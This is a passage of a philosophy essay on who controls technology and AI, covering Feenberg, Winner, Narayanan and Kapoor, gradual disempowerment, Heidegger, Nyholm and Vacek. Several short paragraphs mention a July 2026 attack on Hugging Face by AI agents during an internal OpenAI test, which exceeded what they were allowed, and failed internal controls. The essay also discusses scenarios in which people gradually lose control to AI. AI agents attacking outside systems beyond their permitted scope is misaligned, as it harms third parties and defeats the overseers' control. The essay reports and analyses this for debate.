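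In Di Nucci's terms, the company's engineers did less of the controlling, but the company may have kept control of its product. It set an ambitious goal and achieved it, and its automated reviewers may catch errors that tired people would miss. The evidence does not show how robust this control is. The people now supervising the AI mostly learned to judge code by writing it, much as Bainbridge's supervisors had once run their plants by hand. A serious failure in a part of the program that no engineer has read would be a harder test, and the study's measures do not show how well the company would cope.

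He and his colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly they review it, as well as for output. Companies should also, they advise, decide in advance which changes can go through without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. This would at least make the delegation deliberate. For example, a company could let AI approve a change to the colour of a button but require an engineer to read any change to the payment system.

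Another response is to change what reviewers look at. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) proposes that reviewers for academic journals mostly ignore the writing, because its quality no longer separates good research from bad. Well-written papers used to be evidence of months of work, but are now available on demand. Reviewers would still need something else to judge, such as the data or a program they can run, and checking these properly usually takes longer than reading a paper. Kostakos also predicts that AI will eventually both write the papers and review them, but gives only an argument for this, with no data.

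## Who holds control over digital systems

If AI systems come to review research papers as well as write them, as Kostakos predicts, publishers will choose the systems and authors will have to accept the choice. Whether "we" would then have lost control depends on who "we" are. The same question arises with ordinary software. Suppose a supermarket chain buys a program that sets cashiers' shifts each day based on how many customers it expects. The managers gain control of the wage bill, but the cashiers, who used to know their hours a month ahead, can no longer promise to collect a child from school. Asking whether people control the program misses this difference, because both groups are people.

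Melman made much the same point about weapons when he wrote that people can be captives only of other people. His remark does not explain why the people in charge so often have machines that help keep them in charge. Feenberg tries to explain this by looking at how engineers choose between designs.

### Designs that suit the people in charge

In *Critical Constructivism*, Feenberg asks why capitalist and communist countries ended up with similar machines and similar managers if, as he believes, people can choose between alternative designs. He answers that the Soviet Union took its industrial methods from the West, where factory owners had needed to get work out of employees with no stake in the firm. Machines that took over the craftsmen's skills made labour cheaper, let the owner set the pace and left workers less able to challenge him. Soviet managers imported this way of running a factory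 along with the machines. Feenberg offers this history in reply to the determinist claim that modern industry requires authoritarian management.

The engineers who designed the machines need not have been prejudiced or careless, since the machines really were efficient given an unmotivated workforce. But other machines might have been efficient in a factory whose workers chose their own managers. Feenberg calls the way social and technical requirements combine in a design its "technical code". In the supermarket's program, the managers' wish not to pay for idle hours has become a technical specification to match staff to expected customers. The programmer could have added a rule requiring at least two weeks' notice before anyone's hours change, but she didn't because the cashiers were not her clients.

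Feenberg uses the term "operational autonomy" for managers' freedom to make such choices without answering to their subordinates. He thinks managers tend to choose designs that preserve this freedom. His digital example is the internet, which was more decentralised before a few large companies came to control much of it and built platforms that collect personal data for targeted advertising.

The Soviet case supports him less than he suggests. Communist managers also wanted obedient workers, and they did not develop their own industrial technology, so we cannot tell whether different designs would have worked as well. A determinist could say that they copied Western methods because nothing else was as good. The competing bicycle designs that Pinch and Bijker studied are better evidence that engineers have real alternatives, but nobody's authority depended on which design was chosen.

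Feenberg thinks outsiders can force a change in the technical code, usually after a technology is already in use. In Flint, Michigan, residents noticed the colour and smell of their tap water, and a scientist who was helping them tested it and found lead. Their observations and the test together gave the residents a demand that engineers could act on. Sometimes a new design satisfies both sides of a dispute, as Feenberg thinks the electric car does for commuters and environmentalists. He admits that the public can be badly wrong, as in the movement against vaccination. But experts overlook things too, and he points out that many environmental measures that are now standard engineering practice began with public protests.

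Another difficulty is that people may not notice when a digital system changes. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X, software moved hostile posts far down participants' feeds or added more of them, and most participants noticed no effect. People cannot protest against a change they have not noticed, so they often depend on researchers to discover it. Those researchers need access from the company or, like Piccardi and colleagues, a way to work without it.

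### What users made of the Minitel

Feenberg has often used the Minitel as an example of users remaking a system. In the early 1980s the French state telephone administration began giving subscribers a small terminal with a screen and a keyboard. It wanted to replace the printed telephone directory and bring France into the computer age. The planners pictured people at home looking up information such as telephone numbers and train times.

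Users of an early service found a way to message one another, which the planners had not intended. Other services then added messaging deliberately. Anonymous conversation, much of it flirtatious or erotic, became one of the most popular uses of the network. In Feenberg's interpretation, users turned a system for distributing information into a medium of communication, and its operators accepted the change.

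Minitel is a stronger case than the students on the back stairs in Paris, because its users got the services changed, while the students found a new use for the stairs without changing them. It also shows that even a state with a telephone monopoly could not determine what people would do with the terminals it gave them.

The Minitel case doesn't show that users can prevail over a system's owner. People paid for most services by the minute, and the telephone administration took a share, so it made more money from long conversations. We cannot tell from this case what would have happened if chatting had cost the administration money. Although users were able to change the Minitel, they never gained a say over the network as a whole. They could not keep it open when France Télécom, the administration's successor, closed it in 2012, even though some people were still using it.

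### Winner's proposal to switch things off

Winner doubted that the usual political remedies are enough. Most people who want to control technology propose laws that anticipate its risks, weigh the costs against the benefits and distribute both fairly. Near the end of *Autonomous Technology*, Winner argued that technology is itself a kind of legislation, because it sets the terms on which people live. A suburb without pavements or buses obliges its residents to own cars almost as effectively as a law could. Yet few people debate these effects in advance. Winner compared this to the delegates sleeping through the American constitutional convention in 1787.

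Winner thought that if technologies work like laws, whether people adopt a technology may matter more than how they regulate it. He listed principles for choosing technologies. Non-experts should be able to understand a system, it should be easy to change, and the people who will live with it should help design it. Systems that make people less dependent are better than those that make them more dependent. But he had little confidence in these principles, because existing technologies take up the available space and money, and nobody knows how to build good alternatives.

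Winner therefore proposed a way to find out, which he called epistemological Luddism. The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, but Winner didn't want anyone to break anything. A group would agree to do without a technology, such as television or the telephone, for a limited time. They would record the discomforts and needs that emerged, then decide whether to take the technology back and on what terms. A school or business could disconnect part of its own system in the same way. Winner thought the most significant experiments would require no action, since people could stop repairing systems that were breaking down and look for something different.

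The first version of the proposal suits digital systems because people can easily switch many of them off and on again. A school could do without its messaging app for a month to find out which messages teachers and parents really needed. They would have to do this together, since a parent who gave up the app alone would just stop receiving the messages. The results would still need interpretation. People miss both cigarettes and hot water when they give them up, so the strength of a need doesn't show whether the need is worth having.

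Refusing to repair failing systems is much harder to defend. Winner said he would not advocate anything that endangered life or safety, but the failing systems he had in mind included water supplies and sewers.

The proposal is also limited because only someone who already has a good deal of control over a system can switch it off to see what happens. The school can disconnect its app, but parents cannot disconnect the software that allocates school places, even if they have the most to learn from doing without it.

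### Control through ordinary institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think people can keep control of AI by much less unusual means. They regard it as a "normal technology", by which they mean that it belongs with electricity and the internet, and they do not mean that its effects will be small. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, takes their view to imply that people can control AI "through normal order". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they restate the core of their argument, which runs roughly as follows:

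1. AI brings benefits and harms when people deploy it, not when developers build it.
2. Many steps separate a new capability from its effects on society. Companies have to turn models into products, users have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt.
3. Many of the limits on what AI can do lie outside the AI systems, so a system could not remove them by improving its own design.
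4. People therefore have many opportunities to influence what AI does to society, and they do not need to worry as much about how fast its capabilities grow.

In his talk slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will take decades. He thinks preparations for catastrophic risks are on track, though there is work to do.

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that this gives "us" many points of leverage, where "us" means individuals, organisations, institutions and policymakers. These groups can want very different things. The supermarket chain has plenty of leverage over its scheduling program, while the cashiers have only what their contract, their union and the law give them. The argument shows that somebody will usually be able to intervene, but not that this person will do so on behalf of those who cannot. Narayanan and Kapoor call their view a prescription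 as well as a prediction, so they can answer that institutions ought to protect the cashiers, which is a reasonable hope but not evidence that institutions will do so.

Two critics object to the comparison with earlier technologies. *AI is not normal technology* argues that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, this does not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* points out that automation after the Industrial Revolution mainly took over manual and very repetitive work, whereas Narayanan himself expects AI to automate many kinds of work, including most of a chief executive's decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept both points and keep their four premises, which are about how effects come about. But the objections make it riskier to infer from the history of electricity that institutions will cope with AI.

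The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a more serious problem for the premise about deployment, because the agents that carried it out were taking part in a test inside OpenAI. We could save the premise by counting a model as deployed whenever a company lets it act on a network. But then a model can be deployed before it reaches any customer, and before most of the steps that were supposed to give people time to react.

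The guide also claims that people can control AI without aligning it, and that this does not seem particularly hard. OpenAI's experience partly supports this, since the software that would probably have caught its agents already existed, but companies can neglect even easy precautions.

### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor's view of what governments should do also depends on institutions working well. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who agrees with them that AI affects jobs slowly but disagrees about its dangers. He thinks AI is abnormal because even its developers don't know what risks will emerge, and that governments are therefore justified in keeping some products off the market.

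They argue for resilience instead, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, governments could help hospitals and schools find weaknesses in their networks, and have companies that make synthetic biological material screen their orders. These measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI. They argue that restricting developers would achieve less, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. To keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation, a government would need ever greater powers over what people may build and publish.

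Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a weakness in this plan. Resilience requires a legislature to fund it and many agencies to work together, and they think the US federal government is bad at both. It had taken no concrete action even on audits and transparency, which people on both sides of the debate support. They conclude that the country should get better at ordinary policymaking. Thompson could reply that a government unable to protect its hospitals in time may have to restrict a model, even if better government would be preferable.

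### Losing influence by no longer being needed

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, also expect AI to change society step by step, but they think people could lose control that way. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states now serve people's interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them doing so partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
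3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. A loss of influence in one area leads to losses in others, for instance when companies use their wealth to influence the law.
6. In the end people may be unable to command resources or affect what happens to them, which could threaten even their survival.

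The second step is the most original. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated, whatever its ministers think of them. It also has to consider that soldiers sent to break up a protest might refuse. If machines produced the revenue and did the policing, the government could still hold elections but would have fewer reasons to care what citizens wanted. This could happen even if no AI system sought power or disobeyed anyone.

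*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts much of this but denies that everyone would lose influence. People who earned no wages could still own capital, and governments could tax any income AI systems had. Presidents and the heads of AI companies would also have AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose power, and because there are few such people, they could probably agree on how to prevent it. So if developers can make AI do what people want, a small group will probably gain enormous power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that people could respond to problems as they appeared, and that handing decisions to a reliable AI may increase people's effective control, as hiring a good chef did for Di Nucci's restaurant owner.

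Defenders of the original argument answer that people with formal power may not keep real power. Officials in Britain still collect taxes in the king's name, but he doesn't decide how much they collect or how the government spends it. This example shows that someone can hold formal power without real power. It is less useful for showing that power can slip away unnoticed, because Parliament fought a war against one king before beheading him, and another lost his throne in 1688.

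For most people, this dispute matters less than it seems. If *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is right, humanity keeps control in the sense that some people have it. But a cashier who has lost her wages and her influence on the government has lost control of most of what matters to her, whether a few dozen people are in charge or nobody is.

### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues' argument as technologically determinist. He says they include only feedback that makes things worse, and describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects some people to depend on the AI industry for their living and defend it, while others lose their jobs or independence and organise against it. He also expects the outcome to differ between countries, because the European Union's tradition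 of protecting workers may soften the shock, while the Chinese Communist Party has a firm grip on the economy and public debate.

Jedlička adds that people react to what they think is coming, much as customers can ruin a sound bank by believing that it will fail. The greatest upheaval might therefore come from people expecting very powerful AI, before anyone has built it. He calls this a "social singularity", in contrast to the technological singularity, a hypothetical threshold in the development of AI itself.

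He is right that people are unlikely to remain passive. His examples include the Luddites and the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on the use of AI. But resistance does not answer the second step of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. The screenwriters won restrictions because the studios needed scripts and could not get them elsewhere. A strike puts little pressure on an employer who can replace the strikers the same day. If people's labour becomes less necessary, they will have the most power to resist early on, when many may not yet see a reason to.

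In the economy as a whole, this loss of bargaining power has hardly begun. Narayanan and Kapoor report Thompson's observation that American unemployment was below 5 per cent and that employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. These observations fit both the view of AI as a normal technology and the early stages of what Kulveit and colleagues describe, so they don't show which account is right.

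### Who can inspect, change or stop an AI model

Laws and agreements already give parties other than developers some control over AI models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer and require access to a model, including its source code, to evaluate it. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that does not comply can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

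In the United States, by contrast, President Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court.

| | Inspect the model | Change it | Stop it |
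|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | yes, without necessarily understanding it | yes, by further training or new instructions | yes, except for copies that others have downloaded |
| **European Commission** | yes, including by testing it | can require changes to reduce a serious risk | can require its withdrawal from the EU market |
| **Auditor under the accord** | as far as the company cooperates | no | no |
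| **US government under the accord** | no | no | no |
| **User** | only its answers | only through instructions and settings | only for herself |

The US government has legal powers apart from the accord. For example, Kapoor and Narayanan mention that the president could invoke the Defense Production Act. But they call this kind of unilateral action extraordinary, because it bypasses the ordinary lawmaking process.

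The European powers apply mainly to models on the market. The AI Act exempts most research and testing before a model's release, so it would probably have given the Commission little authority over the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. The accord covers companies' internal controls, which failed at OpenAI, but a company that ignored it would break no law.

The AI Act is a good example of the control through ordinary institutions that Narayanan and Kapoor hope for. Elected legislators debated and amended it, and companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in court. The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on models more than five years after the first proposal. The accord is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor complain about. The federal government obtained a promise of outside audits, which they support, but did not pass a law requiring the audits.

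The Commission's power also illustrates the second step of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Its threat to remove a model from the European market is effective because developers want European customers. Those customers have influence because companies need their money, which most customers earn by working. If they lost their wages and had no other income, the Commission would keep its legal powers, but its threat would be weaker.

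Hugging Face does not appear in the table, because in July it was not the developer, regulator, auditor or user of the models that attacked it. It could defend its own systems but had no right to inspect or stop OpenAI's tests.

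## Whether complete control is worth wanting

Hugging Face would have been safer if OpenAI had had more control over its agents, but more control is not always better. Nyholm takes an example from Yampolskiy. If a self-driving car obeys every spoken order at once, a passenger who says "stop" on a motorway may cause a crash. She has more direct control over this car than over one that first looks for a safe place to pull in, but she is less able to achieve her goal of arriving alive.

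The example shows only that direct control over a machine can interfere with other goals. Some philosophers go further and argue that the wish to master technology is itself a mistake, or that complete control over certain machines would be objectionable even if it were perfectly safe.

### Heidegger on the wish for mastery

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger, in *The Question Concerning Technology*, an essay from the 1950s, makes the first of these arguments. He gives ordinary words unusual meanings, but in plain terms the argument runs roughly as follows:

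1. Technology is a means to human ends. This instrumental definition is correct, and it fits a hydroelectric plant as well as a sawmill.
2. A correct description can still miss what matters most about a thing.
3. The instrumental definition misses that every kind of technology involves a way of seeing the world.
4. Modern technology involves seeing everything as stock to keep ready for use.
5. People who see technology only as a means think that they must master it, which is to treat technology itself as something to keep in order and ready for use.
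6. The wish to master technology therefore belongs to the outlook of modern technology, and cannot free people from it.

Heidegger supports the third step with the example of a silver chalice. Philosophers traditionally said it has four causes: the silver, the shape, the religious rite it is for, and the smith. Heidegger thinks that, for the Greeks, the smith considers the other three together and so lets the chalice appear as a thing for that rite, rather than simply producing an effect. On this view, making something is a way of "revealing" what it is.

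The fourth step is that modern technology reveals things as resources to be kept ready for use. Heidegger contrasts an old wooden bridge across the Rhine, which joins the banks and leaves the river as it was, with a hydroelectric plant, which makes the river a supplier of water pressure. He answers the objection that the Rhine is still part of the landscape by saying that it is there for tour groups to inspect on demand. His word for things seen in this way is *Bestand*, which his English translator rendered as "standing-reserve", though a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that "resource" or "stock" would be clearer. An airliner on a runway is stock because every part of it has to be ready for take-off.

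People can become stock too, as when managers talk about human resources or a clinic's supply of patients. A forester may walk the same path as his grandfather, but he now serves the paper industry's demand for wood, whether he knows it or not. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025) adds the example of people who take holidays to "recharge" and be more productive when they return.

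Heidegger calls this outlook "enframing" and thinks nobody chose it. As long as people regard technology as an instrument, he writes, they remain "held fast in the will to master it". In *The Turning*, Heidegger (1962) adds that technology only seems to be a means in human hands, when in fact people are lending a hand to it. He fears most that people will lose every other way of seeing things and end up regarding themselves as stock. He does not think machines are evil, or that people must either push on blindly or rebel.

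Heidegger draws too sharp a contrast between old and modern technology. He says that a windmill doesn't store energy, but millers dammed streams to store water for their wheels long before power stations existed. The last step of his argument is weaker still. Someone who fits a guard to a circular saw gains a little more mastery over it without having to think of the timber or the saw's users as stock. People who love the Rhine as a river can keep a stretch of it undammed only if they have some control over the power company.

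The argument is more convincing as a warning about goals. If a clinic's managers see patients only as a supply, better control will get them more of what they already want, and they will not notice what they have left out. Winner raises a similar worry in his account of reverse adaptation, with examples that are easier to check.

### Releasement

In a 1955 speech in his home town, Heidegger recommended an attitude he called *Gelassenheit*, or releasement. He thought people should say both yes and no to technical devices, using them where they are needed but staying free to let go of them at any time. He considered it foolish to attack technology blindly, because everyone depends on it. He also wanted people to stay open to what he called the mystery, a meaning in the growth of technology that they do not yet understand. This requires them to reflect on what they are doing as well as to plan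 and calculate, and Heidegger feared that they would come to accept calculation as the only kind of thinking.

One objection to releasement is that it gives no guidance on particular technologies. Heidegger recommends the same yes and no to a hearing aid, a dam and a television, which doesn't help a council decide whether to allow the dam. Verbeek also describes freedom as a way of relating to technology, but he applies the idea to particular decisions, such as whether to have a scan. A defender could fairly reply that Heidegger was writing about the outlook behind all modern devices and never meant to give such advice, but in saying so the defender would concede the objection.

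Heidegger also told his audience that no group of statesmen, scientists or industrialists could slow or direct the course of history in the atomic age. Yet Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023. He could reply that Germans now treat the wind and the sun as stock instead, but that reply would make his claim, like Ellul's, compatible with any decision about any particular device.

One useful test from releasement is whether a person could let go of a device. This is close to Nyholm's dimension of being able to stop a thing, so Heidegger is still recommending a kind of control, over one's own dependence. The test works best for things people use by choice. A cashier can adopt any attitude she likes toward the program that sets her shifts, but she can't let go of it without losing her job.

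### Masters and slaves

Winner noticed that people describe control over technology in the language of politics but take only one model from it, the absolute power of a master over a slave. Aristotle called slaves living instruments and said that masters would not need them if a shuttle could weave by itself. People who hope automation will free humanity from toil reason the same way, with the machine in the slave's place. Wiener also used this model when he compared an intelligent machine to a clever Greek slave.

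Winner found the same attitude to nature in Francis Bacon, who ranked three ambitions from lowest to noblest: seeking power within one's own country, extending one's country's power over others, and extending humanity's power over the universe. The third seems harmless because, as Winner puts it, nature will not mind being subjugated. He adds that some peoples have prospered without believing that they had to control nature to survive, though he names none.

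Political thought has other ideas about power besides control, including membership, participation and authority based on consent. Winner observed that these seem to have no place in the way people think about technology. Leaving them out is harmless when a weaver uses a loom, since a loom cannot consent to anything, but it matters when a machine also directs people. A supermarket manager who asks only whether the scheduling program does what he wants is thinking of himself as its master, and he leaves out the cashiers, who could have helped decide what the program should do.

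Winner's observation shows that someone who asks only whether people have mastered a machine may overlook whom they control through it, but it does not show that mastery over machines is wrong.

### Nyholm's new control problem

The usual control problem is that people may lose control of AI. Nyholm's "new control problem" is to identify when complete control over a robot or AI system is clearly good, and when there is something wrong with wanting it. His answer depends on the kind of system.

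Control over a tool is useful as a means to other things, such as safety. Control over oneself may also be good in itself. Kant counted self-control as part of a person's inner worth, though only if she also has a good will. People also admire a gymnast's control over her body for its own sake. Nyholm suggests that some AI systems are extensions of their users, because they pursue the users' goals and do part of the users' thinking. Control over such a system would then be a kind of self-control. An organisation can also have self-control, so a military unit that lost control of its AI weapons would show a lack of it.

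It is hard to decide whose self the system extends. A hospital may keep its AI fully aligned with its goals, but if one of those goals is to discharge patients too early, the patients have no reason to value that self-control. Control over an extension of oneself is good only if one uses it for decent ends, which is why Kant's requirement of a good will matters so much here.

Control over another person, by contrast, is usually bad in itself, and slavery is the extreme case. Nyholm doubts that robots will ever be persons, but he thinks a robot that looks and behaves like a human being can represent one. Complete control over it would then symbolise something deeply wrong, even though it would not wrong the robot. But giving up control over such a robot might be unsafe, and Nyholm calls this conflict a control dilemma.

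Nyholm illustrates the issue with the Tesla Bot, which Elon Musk presented in August 2021 as friendly, weak enough to overpower and slow enough to run away from. It had a human shape but no face, and Musk wanted it to take over boring and repetitive tasks. Nyholm thinks the Tesla Bot doesn't need a human form, and that complete control over a much more lifelike version might be morally objectionable. He advises avoiding humanlike robots unless there is a strong reason for them. One possible exception is Kaspar, a robot used in experimental therapy for autistic children, which may need to look human for the therapy to work.

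Robot makers have other reasons for making robots humanlike, and Lemaignan and colleagues (2026) think three of them deserve more doubt than they get: that a human shape is the most efficient for work in places built for people, that humanlike robots could do everything people can, and that they are the next stage of the global AI race. Even if the first is right, it justifies hands and legs more than a lifelike face, so makers could accept it and still follow much of Nyholm's advice.

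As it stands, the argument from symbols would also count against puppetry. A puppeteer has complete control over a figure that represents a person, and nobody finds this distasteful. Nyholm could answer that the puppeteer is telling a story, whereas someone who orders a lifelike servant about all day is playing the master herself. This is a good answer, but it implies that the owner's conduct matters more than how much control she has.

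### Vacek's reply

The philosopher Daniela Vacek questions two of Nyholm's assumptions. The first is that people want complete control. A jealous man may want to decide what his partner wears and whom she meets, but he does not want to decide how often she blinks. Complete control over an AI system would also defeat the purpose of having one, because its owner would have to decide everything it did. Vacek therefore replaces complete control with "considerable" control, which is extensive and robust enough for the situation.

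She also disputes the assumption that control over another person is normally wrong. Parents control their children, teachers their pupils, and research project leaders their staff. Such control can even be a duty, because the people in charge are responsible for what happens under them. Its limits depend on the role. An employer may check employees' work but not interfere with their religion. If considerable control over real people is often permissible, a robot's resemblance to a person is not enough to make controlling it wrong.

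This is a strong reply to the general claim, but the comparison with parents and employers is imperfect. An employee agrees to a contract and can resign. A small child does neither, but her parents are supposed to act for her good and to give up control as she grows up. A robot's owner controls it for his own purposes and never has to stop. If the robot is not a person, this does it no injustice, but then the owner's control is permissible because the robot is not a person, and the comparison adds little.

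Vacek does not say whether the worry is about the robot or the people around its owner. An owner who gets used to giving the robot orders might begin to treat those people in the same way. Neither philosopher's argument can settle whether owners do this, which would have to be tested by experiment.

### A navigation app

Suppose a woman drives to work with an app that chooses her route. On the instrumental view, the app is a tool, and she controls it if it gets her there on time. Heidegger's description also fits surprisingly well. The app treats every street as capacity for traffic, and because it estimates delays from the movements of drivers' phones, she is part of its stock of data as well as its user. But this description doesn't help her decide whether to use the app. Releasement is somewhat more practical, since it would mean making sure she could still find her way without the app,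 perhaps by switching it off once a week.

If a navigation app sends a driver down a quiet side street to save two minutes, it does exactly what she asked, but the residents get the traffic. Giving drivers more control could make this worse. Winner's point about consent is the most useful one here because it concerns what say the residents should have.

For Nyholm, the app might count as an extension of the driver's agency, because she chooses the destination and uses the app to do some of her thinking. This holds only while the route serves her goals. If the company began to favour roads that pass its advertisers' shops, she would partly be carrying out the company's plans. Vacek's first point also applies, because a driver with complete control would choose every turn herself and have no use for the app. Vacek's second point supports letting a town council close the side street to through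 traffic on the app during school hours, because the council would have considerable control over other people's journeys, but for a limited purpose.

### A companion robot

Suppose a widower buys a lifelike robot that talks to him in the evenings. Heidegger would see the robot as company kept ready, like the airliner on the runway, and would worry that the man will come to expect the same readiness from his friends. The worry is reasonable, but releasement is hard to practise here because he may have bought the robot in order to become attached to it.

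Nyholm's objection is strongest here, because the widower can start, silence and dismiss something that looks like a person. The human form also seems avoidable, since nursing homes already comfort residents with Paro, a robot shaped like a baby seal, though the widower may want conversation, which Paro does not offer. Vacek would allow him and the maker to control the robot as far as its purpose requires, for instance by checking that it is safe and really helps him. She thinks it would probably be unacceptable to make such a robot utter slurs or destroy itself. Ruling out self-destruction must not prevent him from switching the robot off.

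The master and slave model fits the widower's relation to the robot uncomfortably well, but it leaves out the company that made the robot. When the company behind the chatbot Replika changed its software in 2023, some users grieved as if they had lost a partner. The robot's maker could likewise change the widower's companion without asking him. Designers might try to meet Nyholm's objection by having the robot sometimes refuse an order. It would then look less like a servant, but the company would have decided when it refused, so some of the widower's control would pass to the company.
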